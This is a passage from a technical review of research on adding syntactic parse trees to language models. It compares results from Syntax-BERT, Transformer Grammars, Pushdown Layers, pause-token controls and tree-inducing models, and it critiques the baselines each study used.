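The graph network adds new layers to BERT. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Syntax-BERT*, built the tree into the attention that BERT already has. They ran each attention layer many times over with the same weights but with a different mask M each time:

weights = softmax( (QKᵀ ⊙ M) / √d )

Q and K contain the queries and keys, *d* is their length, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. M has a 1 for each pair of words in a particular relation and a 0 for every other pair. One mask might connect every word to the word it depends on, and another might connect words that are three links apart. As written, the formula sets the other pairs' scores to 0, but the softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight, so those words still get some attention. Three relations, distances of up to 15 links, and two kinds of tree (dependency and constituency) gave 90 masks.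 A further attention step learns which of the 90 results are useful for the task.

The researchers tested the method on GLUE, a collection of English tests that includes sentiment, paraphrases, inference and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The average scores were:

| Model | Without trees | With trees |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| BERT-base | 77.4 | 78.5 |
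| BERT-large | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| T5-large | 86.3 | 86.8 |

All six models improved. To check whether the trees were responsible, Bai and colleagues replaced the masks with random ones, keeping the number of parameters the same. The real masks raised BERT-large's scores on tests of sentiment, grammaticality and sentence similarity by 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0 points, while the random masks raised them by 0.1, 0 and 0.4.

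This is better evidence for parser trees than most of these studies offer, but random masks are a weak baseline. They separate neighbouring words as often as distant ones, and nearby words usually matter to each other whether or not a tree links them. A mask that connected each word to those within three places of it would have the same advantage over random masks without using a parser.

Bai and colleagues also ran a structural probe on the new models. UUAS rose from 79.8% to 81.1% for BERT-base and by similar amounts for two larger models. They take this as a sign that the models represent more syntax. But these models receive the parser's tree as part of their input, so some increase is to be expected, and the increase is weak evidence of what the models learned.

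### Balanced trees do at least as well

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks*, compared parser trees with trivial ones. A balanced tree keeps dividing a sentence in half, whatever the words are. It would split the running example into "The dogs near" and "the cat bark", neither of which is a phrase. They also tested graphs of a sentence's meaning, which show what each verb applies to, against a simple chain of neighbouring words. In each case a graph network processed RoBERTa's final hidden states. Links in trees and graphs normally have labels, and the trivial ones received random labels. These are the averages on GLUE:

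| Structure | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Parser's dependency tree | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| Balanced tree | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Parser's meaning graph | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Chain of neighbouring words | 87.2 | 89.7 |

The balanced trees gained more than twice as much as the parser trees in the smaller model and twice as much in the larger one. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would have concluded that syntax helps. The result is consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that chains came close to parser trees in sentiment analysis.

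Further tests showed that most of the improvement comes from giving the classifier information about all the words, and that the links between them hardly matter. Plain RoBERTa passes the classifier only one vector, the hidden state of a marker at the start of the text. The version with a graph network also passes a summary of all the other hidden states. When Yu and colleagues kept this summary but removed the graph network, the smaller model still scored 64.5 on CoLA, compared with 63.1 for plain RoBERTa and 64.8 with the full meaning graph. Replacing the graph network with ordinary transformer layers of about the same size also gave 64.8.

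Balanced trees may have beaten parser trees because they are shallower, which lets information cross the sentence in fewer steps. The experiment used the same models and tasks as *Syntax-BERT*, and the gains were about the same size without any syntax. This doesn't directly refute *Syntax-BERT*, which uses trees in a different way.

### Gated tree cross-attention

Most of this work used models like BERT. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, added constituency trees to two next-word models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their aim was to improve the models' grammar without damaging their other abilities, so they left the original weights unchanged and added a side branch that the model can largely ignore. It works as follows:

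1. A parser builds a constituency tree for each sentence in advance.
2. For each phrase, the branch averages the vectors of its tokens and multiplies the result by a matrix that depends on how high the phrase is in the tree.
3. Each layer of the model reads the phrases at one height. The lowest layers get the smallest phrases, and higher layers get larger ones.
4. The tokens' hidden states supply the queries, and the phrases supply the keys and values. A token can't attend to a phrase that ends after it.
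5. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the output of each attention head.

The model then adds the gated output, ΔH, to its hidden states:

H_new = H + 0.15 · m · ΔH

The value of *m* is 1 for most tokens and 0 for the answer options in a multiple-choice question, so that the trees don't change the options directly. The factor 0.15 limits the branch's influence.

Training had three stages, all on multiple-choice questions. The first trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model's frozen weights. The second trained only the tree branch, and the third trained both together. The researchers compared the result with a "LoRA-only" model, which had the same number of training steps but no trees, and with a "single-stage" model, which had the trees but trained everything at once:

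| Model | Version | BLiMP (%) | CoLA | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 78.6 | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA-only | 80.9 | 53.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Single-stage, with trees | 80.3 | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Three stages, with trees | 83.1 | 56.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 80.0 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA-only | 80.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
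| Llama-3-8B | Single-stage, with trees | 80.4 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Three stages, with trees | 84.6 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

On BLiMP, the standard set of minimal pairs, both models improved by more than 4.5 points over their original versions. But half of Qwen's gain also appears in the LoRA-only model, which leaves 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama that might be due to the trees. On CoLA, the other grammar test, Qwen scored higher before any of this training.

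The LoRA-only baseline also trains far fewer parameters, about 10 million compared with 1.55 billion for Qwen with trees and 2.43 billion for Llama with trees. The single-stage model has the same trees and parameters as the full method but did slightly worse than LoRA-only on BLiMP, so adding trees and parameters doesn't always improve results. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a branch of the same size that is trained in the same three stages but takes input other than parser trees.

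Gao and colleagues did test damaged trees on Qwen. BLiMP accuracy was 78.3% with trees from a smaller version of the parser, 74.4% with random trees and 60.6% with permuted ones. They conclude that the gains come from consistent syntactic structure and not just from extra capacity. But all of these scores are below the original model's 78.6%. If the model had been retrained with random trees, the gate could have learned to close, leaving accuracy close to the LoRA-only score. The drops look more like what happens when a model trained on good trees is given bad ones, and Gao and colleagues don't state whether they retrained it. If they didn't, the test shows that the model depends on its trees, but not that it needed syntactic ones to improve. They also didn't test balanced or right-branching trees, the kind of control that had changed the conclusion on GLUE.

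The BLiMP gain may also come from information about later words. A token can't attend to phrases that end after it, but the parser uses the whole sentence to build the tree. When the model predicts the word after "The dogs near the cat", it can use a vector for those five words as a phrase, and the parser may have grouped them partly because of the verb that follows. An ungrammatical sentence might also get an unusual tree, which would give the model evidence of the error before the error appears. Rebuilding the tree at each word, from the preceding words only, would remove this advantage over an ordinary left-to-right model.

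The method did make Qwen's answers more stable. Gao and colleagues reworded 1,000 questions without changing the answers, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. With trees, the model gave the same answer to both versions 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% for LoRA-only and 94.2% for the single-stage model. The model with trees still makes errors on BLiMP, mostly in sentences where a word like "what" stands for a missing phrase. For example, it prefers "Kendra saw what Maria isn't hiding some ice cream" to the grammatical "Kendra saw some ice cream that Maria isn't hiding".

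### Writing the tree into the prompt

The simplest method is to put the parse in the prompt, which needs no new parameters. *SR-LLM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten tasks with parse trees, logical formulas and meaning graphs. Each structure was inserted either in its usual notation or as a plain English description. The main results are averages over the three types of structure.

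The usual notation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on all ten tasks and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on nine each. The descriptions raised scores on all ten tasks for Llama, eight for GPT-3.5 and only four for GPT-4o-mini. The better models gained less, and all three are far behind the models of late 2026.

Llama's gains may not come from syntax. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, generated the parse trees, the logical formulas and some of the meaning graphs, and GPT-4o-mini polished the descriptions. The prompt could therefore include some of the stronger models' interpretation of the sentence.

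Zhang and colleagues obtained larger gains by fine-tuning Llama on a mixture of examples with and without structures. On a paraphrase test, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 81.0% with structures in the prompt and 68.7% without. Both figures are low. In Glavaš and Vulić's experiment, BERT, a far smaller model, got 92.4% of English paraphrases from the same collection right without trees. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that the structures made up for a weakness in the fine-tuned model that better training could have removed.

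Two studies from 2026 also report improvements. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* finds that including dependency information in the prompt helps language models label semantic roles, with an F1 of 42.2%. It attributes this to more stable output, such as marking a phrase as one continuous span, rather than to better classification. For comparison, fine-tuned BERT-base had an F1 of about 87% on the two datasets that Sachan and colleagues used.

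*Explainable Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Dependency-guided Large Language Model* (2026) fine-tuned models to judge the sentiment toward a particular thing in posts with text and images, using dependency trees pruned to the words around that thing. The trees usually helped, more reliably for Qwen models than for Ministral-3-8B. Moderate pruning worked best because it removed irrelevant text while keeping enough context. A window of nearby words might have much the same effect, so here too a trivial tree would be a useful comparison.

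### Whether the models already have the information

The gains may be small because pretraining has already taught the models what a parser tree contains. The results in *Syntax-BERT* fit this explanation, since trees added 2.7 points to a transformer without pretraining but only 0.5 to T5-large. The trend isn't steady, though, because BERT-large gained slightly more than BERT-base.

Glavaš and Vulić looked for direct evidence by measuring how much the parsing step changed a model's hidden states. They put the average hidden state of each test sentence into a matrix, X₁ before training and X₂ after, centred both, and calculated

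similarity = ‖X₂ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₁ᵀX₁‖ · ‖X₂ᵀX₂‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the sentences have the same arrangement in both cases, apart from rotation and overall scale. Learning to parse barely changed BERT's lower layers, which Glavaš and Vulić interpret as a sign that the treebank's syntax was already there. But the lower layers changed little under most kinds of training they compared, so this isn't specific to syntax. The upper layers changed about as much as they did when BERT learned natural language inference, but in a different way. BERT did learn something new from the treebank, then, but apparently not what inference required.

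The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the annotators' trees. With late fusion, these correct trees raised F1 in role labelling by 2.2 points for BERT-large and 2.0 for RoBERTa-large, so the models still lack some of the syntactic information the trees contain.

Newer models can't fully replace a parser either. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026), a dedicated parser was more accurate than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, even when their prompts included similar sentences with correct trees. Those examples improved every language model, which suggests that part of the difficulty is following the treebank's conventions. Fine-tuning on a treebank, as in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, can teach a model such conventions.

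### Whether parser errors are to blame

Parser errors clearly matter in role labelling, where replacing correct trees with ones that are 93% correct removed the whole benefit. A likely reason is that parsers make most of their mistakes on ambiguous phrases and long sentences, as BERT does. A parser rarely misattaches "the", but BERT can already handle that word without a tree. The parser's correct links would then be mostly redundant, and its errors would mislead the model in the places where correct links could have helped. This would also explain how trees from annotators can help a model that gains nothing from a parser's. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by correcting only the links that both BERT and the parser get wrong.

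But parser errors can't explain the other results. Glavaš and Vulić trained their models directly on treebanks, so the models had no separate parser's errors to learn. Entity recognition didn't improve even with trees from human annotators. On GLUE, balanced trees led to better scores than the parser's trees, even though balanced trees are linguistically wrong in nearly every respect.

### Whether the tasks need syntax

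Many language-understanding tests may not require a parse tree. Glavaš and Vulić cite three studies in which BERT often made similar predictions for normal sentences and for corrupted ones, including some with their words in random order. If a model can classify a scrambled sentence, a tree for the original can't add much. But these studies show only how BERT solves such tests, and a model that relied more on word order might still score higher.

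If this explanation is right, trees should help most in tasks that depend directly on syntax. Annotators' trees raised F1 by 3.5 points in role labelling, where the system has to find the subject and object of each verb. They did not raise it at all in entity recognition, where a name is usually recognisable from the words around it. BERT's gain from learning to parse was also larger on HANS than on ordinary inference.

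CoLA, GLUE's test of grammaticality, doesn't fit the pattern. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, parser trees raised the smaller RoBERTa's CoLA score by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.2 for balanced trees, even though CoLA should depend on syntax more than any other part of GLUE. Parser trees may help so little here because a parser assigns a tree to every sentence, including ungrammatical ones, and the tree doesn't mark the errors.

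Role labelling therefore remains the clearest case where a tree's content matters. Extra parameters can't explain the gain, because the same graph network did no better than plain BERT when it used parser trees. Yu and colleagues leave such tasks to future work, so it is still unknown how a balanced tree would do on them. It probably wouldn't help, since parser trees with 93% of their links correct didn't.

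## Pretraining language models on trees

By the end of pretraining, a model may already have learned most of what a parse tree contains, so trees might help more if the model trained on them from the start. Syntactic language models do this by learning from sentences with brackets added to show their trees, predicting the words and brackets together from left to right.

### Words and brackets in one sequence

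With its phrases slightly simplified, the running example becomes

(S (NP The dogs (PP near (NP the cat NP) PP) NP) (VP bark VP) S)

Each word, opening bracket and closing bracket counts as one symbol, so the six words become 16 symbols. An ordinary next-word model can learn from such text without any change to its design. After "cat", it should predict three closing brackets, then "(VP", and only then the verb. By that point, the brackets have marked "the cat" as part of a larger phrase that is now complete. The probability of a sentence *x* together with its tree *y* is the product of the probabilities of all the symbols:

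p(x, y) = Π p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is the *i*-th symbol. The probability of the sentence alone is the sum over all its possible trees:

p(x) = Σ p(x, y)

The inside-outside algorithm computes this sum efficiently when every rule has a fixed probability, as in the small grammar that gave "saw dogs near cats" two trees. A transformer's predictions can depend on every earlier symbol, so the algorithm doesn't apply. In *Transformer Grammars*, Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022) instead had a separate parser propose 300 trees for each sentence and added up the probabilities the language model gave them. The result is a lower bound on p(x), because it leaves out all other trees.

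Some tests need the probability of a word given only the words before it. For these, the model builds partial trees itself, and a search keeps the few hundred most probable ones. The search compares only partial trees with the same number of words. Brackets are much easier to predict than words, so comparing sequences of equal length would favour those that keep adding brackets instead of the next word.

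### The masks in Transformer Grammars

Brackets show a model where phrases begin and end, but ordinary attention doesn't have to make any use of them. Sartran and colleagues added masks that force the model to combine each finished phrase into a single vector. The model keeps a list, called a stack, of the positions it can still attend to. In the running example, the masks work as follows:

1. The model adds each opening bracket and word to the stack until it reaches the end of "the cat".
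2. At the closing bracket of "the cat", it can attend only to that phrase. The resulting vector replaces the phrase on the stack.
3. A second copy of the closing bracket attends to everything on the stack and predicts the next symbol. The copy is necessary because the first one has no access to the rest of the sentence.
4. The same steps combine "near" with the vector for "the cat", and then "The dogs" with the vector for "near the cat".

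When the model predicts "bark", its only information about the earlier words is a single vector for "The dogs near the cat". It can't attend to "cat" directly, so it has to learn to record in that vector that the phrase as a whole is plural.

Sartran and colleagues trained three kinds of model with 252 million parameters each on about 40 million words of newspaper text, and repeated each training run 100 times. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. They also used a set of syntactic generalisation (SG) tests. In one, the last verb should be more surprising in "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted" than in "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated".

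| Training text | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents | SG tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
| Words and brackets, ordinary attention | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Words and brackets, with masks | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

The brackets account for 10.7 of the 13 points gained on the SG tests, and the masks for the other 2.3. The masks also make the model much worse on whole documents, where it can access an earlier sentence only through a single vector, which makes it hard to repeat a name from that sentence. Consistent with this, the masks lowered the log probability of words last seen in an earlier sentence by 0.29, compared with 0.10 for words already seen in the current sentence.

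Correct trees matter here, unlike in the GLUE experiments, where balanced trees did better than parser trees. When Sartran and colleagues rearranged the brackets into left-branching, right-branching or reversed trees, the models with masks scored only 52% to 57% on the SG tests, well below the model trained on words alone. The rearranged brackets kept their original labels, which no longer fit the phrases, so the models also had to use capacity to predict noise. That could explain why they did worse than the words-only model, but not why the models with correct trees did so much better.

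*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) applies the same approach to dependency trees and reports better results than constituency-based models in both word prediction and syntactic generalisation.

### Pushdown Layers and structure distillation

Brackets make the text about three times as long, so training takes more compute. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) leaves the text unchanged and stores the tree separately, as a number for each word that shows how deeply it is nested so far. After "The dogs", the numbers are 1 and 1. When the model predicts "bark", it also predicts that the new word attaches to "The dogs", and the numbers become 2, 2 and 1. Each layer adds a learned vector for each word's depth to that word's attention key, so attention heads can learn to skip the words inside a finished phrase but don't have to.

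On the same newspaper text, Pushdown Layers raised the SG score from 69.5% to 82.3% and accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs from 70.1% to 75.6%, with almost no change in perplexity. On Wikipedia text, a plain model needed over 40 million tokens to overtake a Pushdown model trained on 10 million. When Murty and colleagues added the layers to an already pretrained GPT-2, its scores rose by at most 0.9 points on three classification tasks and fell by 0.3 on a fourth.

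Structure distillation doesn't give the final model any trees at all. Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, first trained a syntactic language model based on a recurrent network, then trained BERT to imitate its word predictions. The difficulty is that BERT can use the words on both sides of a blank. In "The dogs by the window ___ the cat", a model that has read only the first half may favour "bark", which doesn't fit the second half. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained another syntactic model to read from right to left, and combined the two:

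p(w | left, right) ∝ p(w | left) · p(w | right) / p(w)

Both predictions reflect how common the word is, so dividing by its overall probability, p(w), avoids counting this twice. Half of BERT's training loss came from imitating these probabilities, and the other half from predicting the actual word as usual.

The new BERT made 2% to 21% fewer errors than the original on six tasks with structured outputs, such as parsing and semantic role labelling, and the gains were larger when it had little data for the task. On GLUE, it got better at judging whether sentences are grammatical but did slightly worse on the rest. These results resemble those from adding trees after pretraining, where correct trees helped most with semantic role labelling. Distillation has the practical advantage that the finished model works exactly like an ordinary BERT and needs no parser.

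### Sixteen ways to combine phrases

Transformer Grammars made several design choices at once. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, separated four of them:

- whether every phrase has exactly two parts;
- whether the text includes opening brackets or only closing ones;
- whether the main transformer or a small separate network computes the vector for a phrase;
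- whether later positions can still attend to the words inside a finished phrase.

This gives 16 designs, each about the size of the small GPT-2. The table compares four of them with a plain model and with one that has brackets but no special treatment of phrases. ROUGE measures the overlap between a generated text and a reference text.

| Model | Perplexity | SG tests (%) | Summaries (ROUGE) | Dialogue (ROUGE) |
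|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.3 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 10.4 |
| Brackets only | 20.0 | 73.1 | 20.9 | 11.0 |
| Transformer Grammars design | 22.3 | 75.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 |
| The same, words left visible | 18.1 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Two-part phrases, closing brackets, separate network | 24.2 | 82.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| The same, words left visible | 20.5 | 80.1 | 20.3 | 10.6 |

Hiding the words of finished phrases made the generated text worse in every design tested. It usually raised scores on the SG tests, but lowered them when the main transformer combined phrases of any length. The four designs that used the separate network for phrases of any length scored 41% to 52% on the SG tests, below the plain model.

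The model with only brackets scored highest on both text generation tasks, so computing a special vector for each phrase seems unnecessary for generating text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its lead over the plain model may come partly from the parser, because the syntactic models received parses of the input text as well as the text itself.

All the syntactic models had a higher perplexity than the plain one, whereas Sartran and colleagues had found that brackets lowered it. Part of the gap could be an artefact, since summing over 300 trees overstates perplexity. Another possible reason is that the brackets in this study had no labels, so they gave less help in predicting the next word. A VP label, for example, makes a verb more likely to follow.

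### Controls for the extra tokens

Brackets could help a model even if they carried no information. Extra tokens between two words give a transformer more computation before it predicts the second word, and give later words more hidden states to attend to. Comparing a model trained on bracketed text with one of the same size trained on plain text doesn't separate this effect from the effect of syntax.

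Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, published in October 2026, included controls for it. They compared 12 configurations, one plain and 11 with brackets. Of these 11, six used ordinary attention, three used masks, and two used different masks in different attention heads. The plain configuration and the six with ordinary attention differ only in their text:

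| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Words only | Cats chase mice |
| One closing bracket per phrase | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S) |
| Two closing brackets | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S) |
| Three closing brackets | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) VP) S) S) S) |
| No opening brackets | Cats chase mice VP) S) |
| Merged closing brackets | (S Cats (VP chase mice ) |
| Shuffled brackets | (S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice |

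The shuffled version has the same symbols as the version with one closing bracket per phrase, but their positions no longer reveal the phrases. Two other controls insert one or two meaningless "pause" tokens after every word. One pause per word makes the text twice as long as the original, compared with about 2.4 times for one closing bracket per phrase. Two pauses make it three times as long, compared with about 3.2 times for two closing brackets.

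### Large syntactic gains at 100 million parameters

Wang and colleagues first trained models with 100 million parameters on BBC news articles. They tested them on BLiMP and the SG tests, and fine-tuned them to write summaries and answer yes/no questions. The main results were:

| Model | BLiMP (%) | SG tests (%) | Summaries (ROUGE) | Yes/no questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 70.8 | 69.8 | 22.0 | 66.7 |
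| One closing bracket | 81.0 | 81.4 | 22.8 | 68.1 |
| Two closing brackets | 81.5 | 79.5 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Two closing brackets, Transformer Grammars masks | 83.3 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 64.5 |
| Shuffled brackets | 67.8 | 76.6 | 21.6 | 68.1 |
| One pause | 70.9 | 75.1 | 22.4 | 62.0 |
| Two pauses | 72.6 | 77.0 | 22.3 | 65.7 |

On BLiMP, brackets raised accuracy by more than 10 points and pauses by less than 2, so extra computation explains little of the gain from brackets. It may explain more than half of the gain on the SG tests, where two pauses added 7.2 points and brackets added 9.7 to 11.6. The model trained on shuffled brackets is a less useful control because Wang and colleagues scored it the same way as the plain model, apparently without the extra symbols it had been trained on.

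The BLiMP scores may also overstate how well the bracket models detect grammatical errors. To score a sentence, the researchers added up its probability over up to 300 trees from a parser. An ungrammatical sentence could cause the parser to miss the language model's most probable trees. The sum would then be too low, and the model would appear to have detected the error. The SG tests avoid this problem because the models build the trees themselves.

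At 500 million parameters, models using the two main bracket formats still scored 10 to 11 points higher than the plain model on BLiMP, but on the SG tests one scored only 2.5 points higher and the other slightly lower. The practical benefit of brackets was already small at this size. The bracket models led the pause models in summarisation by at most 0.2 points, and the plain model was best at yes/no questions.

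The other configurations mostly confirmed that elaborate designs aren't needed. The full masks from Transformer Grammars gave the worst summaries at both sizes. Leaving out the opening brackets gave the best SG scores but worse summaries than keeping them. Using ordinary attention in half the heads and the masks in the other half gave the lowest perplexity. The researchers also reimplemented Pushdown Layers at 100 million parameters, which scored 76.8% on BLiMP and 74.9% on the SG tests. This was better than the plain model but worse than brackets with ordinary attention.

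### The downstream advantage at a billion parameters

For the largest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five models with a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, not counting brackets and pauses. They tested them on 11 downstream tasks, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, as well as on the two syntactic benchmarks:

| Model | Average of 11 tasks (%) | BLiMP (%) | SG tests (%) |
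|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53.2 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| One closing bracket | 53.6 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Two closing brackets | 55.9 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| One pause | 55.2 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Two pauses | 55.8 | 80.4 | 86.6 |

The model with two closing brackets beat the plain model by 2.7 points on the downstream tasks, but a model with two pauses, which carry no syntax, did just as well. The bracket and pause models differed significantly on only two of the 11 tasks. The bracket model was better at yes/no questions, and the pause model was better at choosing a sensible continuation of a text. The pause model had the higher average when the yes/no questions were left out.

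The bracket models also got some help from the parser in these tests. Each possible answer came with its tree, and the researchers scored it using only the probabilities of the words. Because the parser had read the complete answer, a bracket could reveal something about the next word. Counting the brackets' probabilities too would offset this advantage. In a separate check on eight tasks, doing so lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for the model with two closing brackets and by 2.2 points for the model with one, so the help was probably small for the better, two-bracket model.

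Brackets kept a small advantage in syntax. On the SG tests, they raised the score by 1 to 2 points, while pauses lowered it. On BLiMP, their lead over the plain model had shrunk from more than 10 points to between 1 and 2, and one pause helped almost as much as two closing brackets.

Wang and colleagues suggest that syntactic language models may become less competitive with scale. The trend fits this, but the experiments can't show whether the number of parameters or the amount of text is responsible. The billion-parameter models learned from about 100 billion tokens, while the 500-million-parameter models had only 0.8 billion. The 100-million-parameter models saw 10 billion, but these included so many repeated articles that only about 1.2 billion were distinct. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of plain text may see enough evidence to learn the syntax by itself. In 2022, Sartran and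 colleagues' small model scored higher on the SG tests than Chinchilla, a plain model with 70 billion parameters (82.5% against 79.7%). But a plain model with one billion parameters scored 88.0%, so that comparison is a weak argument for trees, even allowing for differences in how the two studies ran the tests.

### Models that induce their own trees

A language model could get the benefits of trees without a parser by learning to build the trees itself. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compares three models designed to do this. In StructFormer and UDGN, one part of the network estimates which words depend on each other, and these estimates limit attention in later layers. GPST builds constituency trees with a neural version of the inside-outside algorithm. None of the three is trained on a treebank, so any tree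 structure they learn must arise because it helps predict words.

The researchers trained each design three times on the same 100 million tokens of English, with different random starting points. The trees varied considerably between runs, which suggests that the data alone did not determine them. For example, GPST's trees overlapped with purely left-branching trees by 16% in one run and 40% in another. Trees also continued to change slightly toward the end of training, when the models' predictions were barely improving.

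The models' trees didn't agree well with parser trees either. StructFormer attached 14% to 26% of words to the right word, and UDGN about 20%. Attaching every word to the next one gave 35% on PUD, a different set of sentences. GPST did better, with an F1 of around 40%, about the same as right-branching trees achieve on the Penn Treebank. Arps and colleagues conclude that the English trees are mostly not trivial. That is true of GPST, whose trees don't closely resemble left-branching or right-branching ones, but it is more doubtful for StructFormer, which attached 80% to 86% of words to one of their neighbours.

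Models that induce trees were not better at grammar overall. An ordinary transformer got 76.3% of BLiMP pairs right, compared with 73.5% for StructFormer, 72.4% for GPST and 69.8% for UDGN. GPST was slightly better than the transformer at subject–verb agreement (87.6% against 85.6%) but much worse at ellipsis. On artificial strings of nested brackets, where the structure is unambiguous, GPST was clearly the best at matching brackets that were far apart. These models can therefore learn a hierarchy that is obvious in the data, but in English too many different trees may be equally useful for predicting words.

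### Trees with a child's amount of text

If trees help mainly when text is scarce, the benefit should be clearest in models that learn from about as many words as a child hears. Estimates for the first five years range from roughly 10 to 50 million. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (February 2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 10 million words, mostly transcribed speech. They also built a benchmark of four constructions that children master despite hearing little or no direct evidence for the rule, including the questions that Chomsky used in his argument for innate preferences. One pair is "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the table will leave?"

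Plain transformers did somewhat better than chance even when the researchers removed all training sentences that directly reveal the rules. After training on 10 million words, they chose the right sentence in 56% of the pairs with questions and 68% of the pairs that test where a word like "what" can't stand for a missing phrase. Children reach about 80% or more on comparable constructions between the ages of four and six, though they are tested differently.

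Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of giving the model a helpful bias:

- Tree-guided attention, which trains the attention weights to follow distances in a parser's dependency tree.
- A short period of training on strings of nested brackets before the English text.
- A preference for nearby words that fades during training, like a child's growing memory.

Tree-guided attention did best on BLiMP and two other broad collections of minimal pairs. On the new benchmark, the differences were much smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with questions and words like "herself". They didn't help with missing phrases, where combining the other two biases worked better.

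Even the broad improvement might not come entirely from trees. The researchers trained the tree-guided model on separate sentences, but trained the models with the other two biases on longer stretches of text. Minimal pairs are also separate sentences, so the tree-guided model may have had an advantage. Comparing it with a plain model trained on the same separate sentences would show how much of the improvement comes from the trees.

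### Scarce text and the cost of parsing

The evidence that trees help is strongest for models trained on little text. A Pushdown model needed about a quarter as many tokens as a plain one to reach the same SG score, and adding brackets raised BLiMP scores by about 10 points when models had around a billion distinct tokens of training text. But these comparisons count only the text that the language model reads. The parser learned from sentences that linguists annotated by hand, and the language model gets some of that knowledge through the trees. A tree-guided model trained on 10 million words has had more help than a child who hears 10 million words, so its success isn't direct evidence about what children need.

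The same dependence on a parser limits the practical value of trees. They should be most useful for languages with little text, but Murty and colleagues point out that such languages often have no good parser. These researchers used English in every experiment where they trained new syntactic language models on natural text, and English has plenty of text and good parsers. A parser transferred from a related language might be accurate enough, but its errors could matter a great deal, because rearranged trees did so much damage in Sartran and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of parse quality.

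For English, where text is plentiful, adding parse trees is harder to justify. A developer has to parse the whole corpus, train on text that is two to three times as long, and possibly parse every prompt when using the model. Pause tokens gave the same downstream accuracy with similar computing power for training and no parser. Using that computing power to train on more text or to train a larger plain model might work better than either, but Wang and colleagues didn't test these options.

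Structure distillation and tree-guided attention avoid part of this overhead because they use trees only during training. Their benefits would also be the most useful to test at a billion parameters, since the finished model would be no slower than a plain one.
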